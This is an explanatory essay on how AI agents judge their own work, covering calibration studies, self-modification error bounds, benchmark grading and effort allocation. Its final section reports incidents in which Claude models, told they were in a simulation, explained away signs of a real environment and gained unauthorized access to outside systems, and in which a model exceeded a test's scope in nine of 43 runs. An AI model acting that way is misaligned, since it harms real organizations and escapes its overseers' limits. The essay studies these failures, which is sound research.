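If each step of a plan has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 steps, the agent needs an error rate of about 0.01% per step. An agent that approves each step separately may therefore approve a plan that it should reject.

Repeated checking does not necessarily stop errors from building up. Jin and colleagues let models revise their medical answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but marked correct by the model, and at most 6% of them ended up correct. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a simple form of self-correction spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. This can happen even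 when the check is fairly accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the check flags 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the 80 right ones. If revision fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged right ones, the agent gains 7 right answers and loses 10.

The damage can be greater if the agent can change how it chooses. Everitt and others showed in 2016 that self-modification is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, because such an agent judges every possible successor by its present goals and never picks a worse one. Tětek and colleagues built on this result by asking what happens if the agent optimizes only approximately.

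In their model, the agent chooses an action at each step and the policy that will make the next choice. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by another factor of γ, which is less than 1. If γ is 0.9, its total can be at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent is an *ε-optimizer* at the start if its expected total is at most ε below the best possible.

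The proof is short. Suppose that, at step *t*, the agent's policy loses δ compared with the original policy, counting value from that step onwards. Seen from the first step, this loss is only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. Since the agent started within ε of the best possible total, this amount is at most ε. The loss at step *t* is therefore at most

ε / γ^(*t*−1),

and it also cannot exceed the whole value available. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limits are:

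| Step | Largest possible loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 6.8 |
| 45 or later | 10 (everything) |

This is only an upper limit, but Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that comes close to it. With these numbers, the agent acts perfectly for 44 steps, with each version installing the next. The version that takes over at step 45 chooses the worst action at every step from then on. Measured from the first step, the total loss is only 0.097, so the original agent still counts as nearly optimal.

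Other kinds of error do not grow like this. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss at any time is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether or not it can modify itself. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 0.2. Tětek and colleagues proved similar fixed limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or too much preference for the near future. An agent with wrong beliefs may still do badly, but self-modification does not make its worst case worse.

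The exponential result assumes that the agent can replace its policy with almost any other at every step, that doing so has no direct effect on the world or its utility, and that nobody can correct it. The result also describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. If the future matters as little as the discounting implies, the loss is as small as it looks from the first step. The danger arises when designers use discounting only to make planning easier but still care about what happens at step 45.

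Evaluating each new version from the moment it takes over would expose the bad version in the example, because its loss would then be 10 instead of 0.097. But someone has to do this evaluation before the new version takes control, and it is also an approximation. If the agent does it alone, the errors that led it to choose a bad successor may also lead it to approve it.

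## How well language models judge their own reasoning

Before an agent approves an answer, a plan or its own successor, it needs to know how often its approvals are right. Researchers can measure this in language models by asking them many questions with known answers. The measurements cover three abilities: telling whether a finished answer is right, predicting success before starting, and acting on that knowledge by stopping, continuing or asking for help. A model can be good at one and bad at another.

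Most studies have the model state its confidence as a probability. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right. *Discrimination* is how reliably the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it states 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which 30 answers are wrong. If it states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, its discrimination is perfect, but an agent that acts whenever confidence exceeds 90% will act on all 30 wrong answers.

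### Knowing whether an answer is right

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated when evaluating their own answers, and that several models could learn to predict whether they knew the answer to a question.

More recent models differ widely. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, gave nine models 100 problems involving text, code and images. Each model stated its confidence before working on a problem and again after answering. The table shows results for three of them. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

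| Model | Discrimination after answering | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 11 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 53 points | 15 points |
| Gemma 4 | 0.66 | 52 points | 4 points |

Gemini 3 Flash ranked its answers by likely correctness about as well as Sonnet 4.6, but its stated confidence was off by 53 percentage points on average. An agent could use that ranking to decide which answers to check first, but could not rely on the stated percentages. To correct them, Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on each model's two confidence reports. Gemma 4 then had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the three models, but its discrimination, or ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, rose only to 0.70. A model can be well calibrated despite weak discrimination if it always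 states a confidence close to its average accuracy. Only Sonnet 4.6 met the researchers' standards on every measure.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it monitors itself. In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested 12 leading models and 460 people on seven tasks that involved noticing uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Accuracy did not predict performance on these tasks, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. They may still be safer to rely on than weaker models, because they make fewer errors.

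The probability a model states may also differ from the one that guides its choices. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* therefore ignored models' self-reports and drew on animal research to test whether models could use their confidence strategically. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs of this ability on both factual and reasoning questions. A follow-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, replicated the result but found that it varied with the type of question and with how confident each model had to be before it acted.

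### Predicting success before starting

An agent that can judge an answer only after producing it has already spent the time and money. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they could solve, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

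In these tests the researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could have used it to solve the task before making its prediction. The results may therefore understate what the models can do in normal use. Another experiment avoided this problem by using 499 longer software tasks, each with up to 70 actions such as reading a file or running a test. After every action, each of ten models estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

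In Barkan and colleagues' study, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the models' estimates to improve. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they later solved, but their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they later failed. As a result, they at first got better at telling the two kinds of task apart, then became worse at it than when they started. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

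A stopping rule based on an agent's confidence can fail badly if that confidence rises with the amount of work done, whether or not the work is succeeding. Suppose an agent abandons a task when its estimated chance of success falls below 40%. It starts a hopeless task with an estimate of 60%, and each action raises the estimate by half a percentage point. After 60 actions the estimate is 90%, and the rule has never triggered.

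Researchers disagree about how well models can predict their own behaviour. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would find a question difficult, whether they would refuse to answer, and what associations they would produce. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better. Ezra and colleagues point out that a model cannot run itself to see what it would do. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. Models may therefore have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but not enough to predict which tasks they will fail.

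### Grading that rewards guesses

A model can give an answer even when it assigns that answer a low probability of being correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models teaches them to do this. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and appear only once in the training data, so even a well-trained model will get many of them wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about such facts, but most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

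Ordinary grading gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 55, gets 50 right and says "I don't know" to the rest. The first model scores higher, 60 to 50. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first model scores 20 and the second scores 45.

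Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize errors and state the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *L* and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The break-even confidence for answering is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 75% if it loses 3 and 90% if it loses 9. With a penalty of 1,000 points it is about 99.9%, which matches the earlier threshold for accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster when the fallback is worth nothing. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends adding these penalties to the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests of honesty would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

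Such grading removes the reason to guess, but a model also needs accurate confidence to respond to it correctly. Suppose a model assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right when only 60% are. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it should decline, but it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points each time.

Barkan and colleagues found a milder version of this when they offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure and could decline any contract. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and ran 512 of these series. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that judged its own ability perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

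All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of their own success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts despite its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. It could already rank the contracts to some extent, but at first it accepted too many. For example, suppose a model accepts only the half of the contracts it thinks it is most likely to complete, and succeeds on 65% of them. If each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, it makes 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per contract offered.

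Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, though every model was still overconfident after nine contracts. Learning from failures this way is practical only when failures do little harm.

### Acting on doubt

In Cao and colleagues' tests, the nine models' stated confidence generally predicted whether they were right, but did not consistently affect how long they reasoned. A model could state low confidence in an answer and still submit it without trying again.

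The researchers then built an outside controller for Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each attempt, the controller either accepts the answer or has the model try again, using a rule fitted to the model's confidence on the 100 practice problems. In a new attempt, the model can use its earlier answers and stated reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning. A separate step chooses among multiple attempts without using the confidence scores, which barely differ between attempts at the same problem.

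On 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, the controller raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It used 2.4 attempts per question on average, and the price per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and combining them reached only 53.7%, at $1.42. The gains depended heavily on the model's confidence in its initial answer:

| Confidence in the initial answer | Accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy with the controller |
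|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

A third of the high-confidence answers were wrong, and the controller did little to fix them because it seldom triggered another attempt when confidence was high. It relies on low confidence to detect errors, so it cannot help with errors the model makes at high confidence.

The main results show that the full system works, but not how much of the gain came from using confidence and how much would have come from extra attempts alone. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full system scored 47%, while a version that retried questions at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

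A model can also act on doubt by looking something up. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested commercial models on textbook questions and on questions outside their training data, such as one about a single day's market report. Without search tools, the models declined to answer 43% to 77% of the outside questions but at most 0.5% of the textbook ones. So they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, but they still tried to answer many questions they had little chance of getting right.

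When search was available, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the outside questions and almost never on the textbook ones, and they answered 83% of the outside questions correctly. Mistral Small searched on 39 outside questions and answered 38 of them correctly. It did not search on the other 152, and it declined to answer 90 of those. These refusals suggest that it could detect when it lacked information, but it did not use the available tool to find it. An evaluator who measured only how often the model declined to answer would have missed this failure to search.

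### Thinking too long and too little

A model *overthinks* if it keeps reasoning after further computation has stopped being worthwhile, and *underthinks* if it stops while it still is. The separate controller that Wen and colleagues trained cut reasoning by about half without lowering average accuracy, which suggests that the models it controlled had been overthinking.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared how people and six reasoning models distribute their effort across 400 visual puzzles. The models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. People seem to have given up early on some puzzles. In the fastest quarter of their failures, they typically made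 only 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

The pattern was similar for questions about intuitive reasoning. On a third task, which tested reasoning about relations, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. When he analysed them together on the same items, the models' successful attempts were shorter. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so there was little evidence. Each model attempted each item only once, so the study compares different models on the same item and cannot show how one model's successful and failed attempts at that item differ.

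A model can allocate its effort well and still spend longer on its failures than on its successes. Suppose a solver has a 50% chance of finding the answer in each minute, stops when it succeeds and gives up after five minutes. Its successes take 1.8 minutes on average and its failures always take five, even if every minute was worth trying. Persistence is also reasonable if nobody charges for the extra text. The text the models wrote is better evidence of waste. On the relational task, failed attempts contained more repeated phrases than successful ones, even after Wang allowed for their length. On the visual puzzles, failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually".

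Extra reasoning can also be wasted when it continues from a bad start. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) cite a finding by Luo and colleagues that models lose nearly 20% of their performance when they begin with a poor approach, and seldom recover by refining it. In that situation a model should start again rather than think longer. This may be why Cao and colleagues' controller did better on a 100-question test when it hid earlier reasoning from new attempts (47%) than when it showed it (40%), although the margins of error overlap.

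Persistence becomes clearly wasteful when several problems share one budget. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once, had a single limit on its reasoning for the whole exam, and could answer in any order. The researchers then measured how strongly the effort on each question was related to its position, its difficulty and its points. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

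| Questions in the exam | Effort and later position | Effort and difficulty | Effort and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and left less and less effort for the later ones. In the 20-question exams, the five models the researchers ran on their own computers did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about as many questions in a 20-question exam (4.7) as in a 10-question one (4.5). When asked to plan their allocation, the models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favour questions worth more points.

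Answering exam questions in order can lose a model a lot of points. In one version of the exams, Fan and colleagues gave each question a random value from 1 to 15. Suppose a model has enough budget for 10 of 20 equally difficult questions and solves all those it attempts. The first ten would be worth 8 points each on average, while the ten most valuable would average about 11.6, raising its score by about 45%. Choosing the most valuable questions requires no insight into its own ability, because the values are printed beside them.

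The study did not include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may ration their effort better. But the result fits how developers usually train and test reasoning models, on one question at a time. A model trained that way never has to give up on one problem to save effort for another.

### Judgment in consequential work

Benchmark questions have answers that a researcher can check, but in most professional work a model has to decide for itself when a draft is finished. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

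In November, Epoch reported on another six models, including newer versions of these two. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

Relying on a first attempt is reasonable when a second would probably not be better. Here the better human work showed that the model's work could be improved, but a model that prefers its own output will have difficulty detecting this. Suppose a draft deserves 65 points and a better version deserves 80, but the model rates its own draft at 85. It will keep its draft even when shown the better version. Asking it to think longer may not help either, if it overrates every new draft in the same way. Eleven tasks from one organization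 are a small sample, but the finding agrees with Jin and colleagues' evidence that models are more likely to accept an error they made themselves.

Models have also made a more serious misjudgment, about whether their actions were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. They came across evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

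The models had some reason to believe the instructions, which would normally have been true. But having good reason to think they were probably in a simulation did not justify going ahead. If acting in the real world would lose 1,000 times what it gains in a simulation, a model should act only when the chance that it is in the real world is below about one in a thousand. A model that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should therefore stop and ask, because the remaining 5% is far above that limit.

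Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents it discusses, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent engages in motivated reasoning when it favours a conclusion because that conclusion lets it do what it already intends to do. For example, an agent that can finish its task only if its environment is a simulation may explain away each sign that the environment is real. More reasoning can then make it more confident in its mistake.

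Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four. That rate, about one in 100 million, understates the risk for models with access to real outside systems, because in most of the transcripts the model had no such access and couldn't have made this mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 better show what can happen when a model has that access. The institute deliberately connected the model to the internet, and both it and Anthropic left the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.
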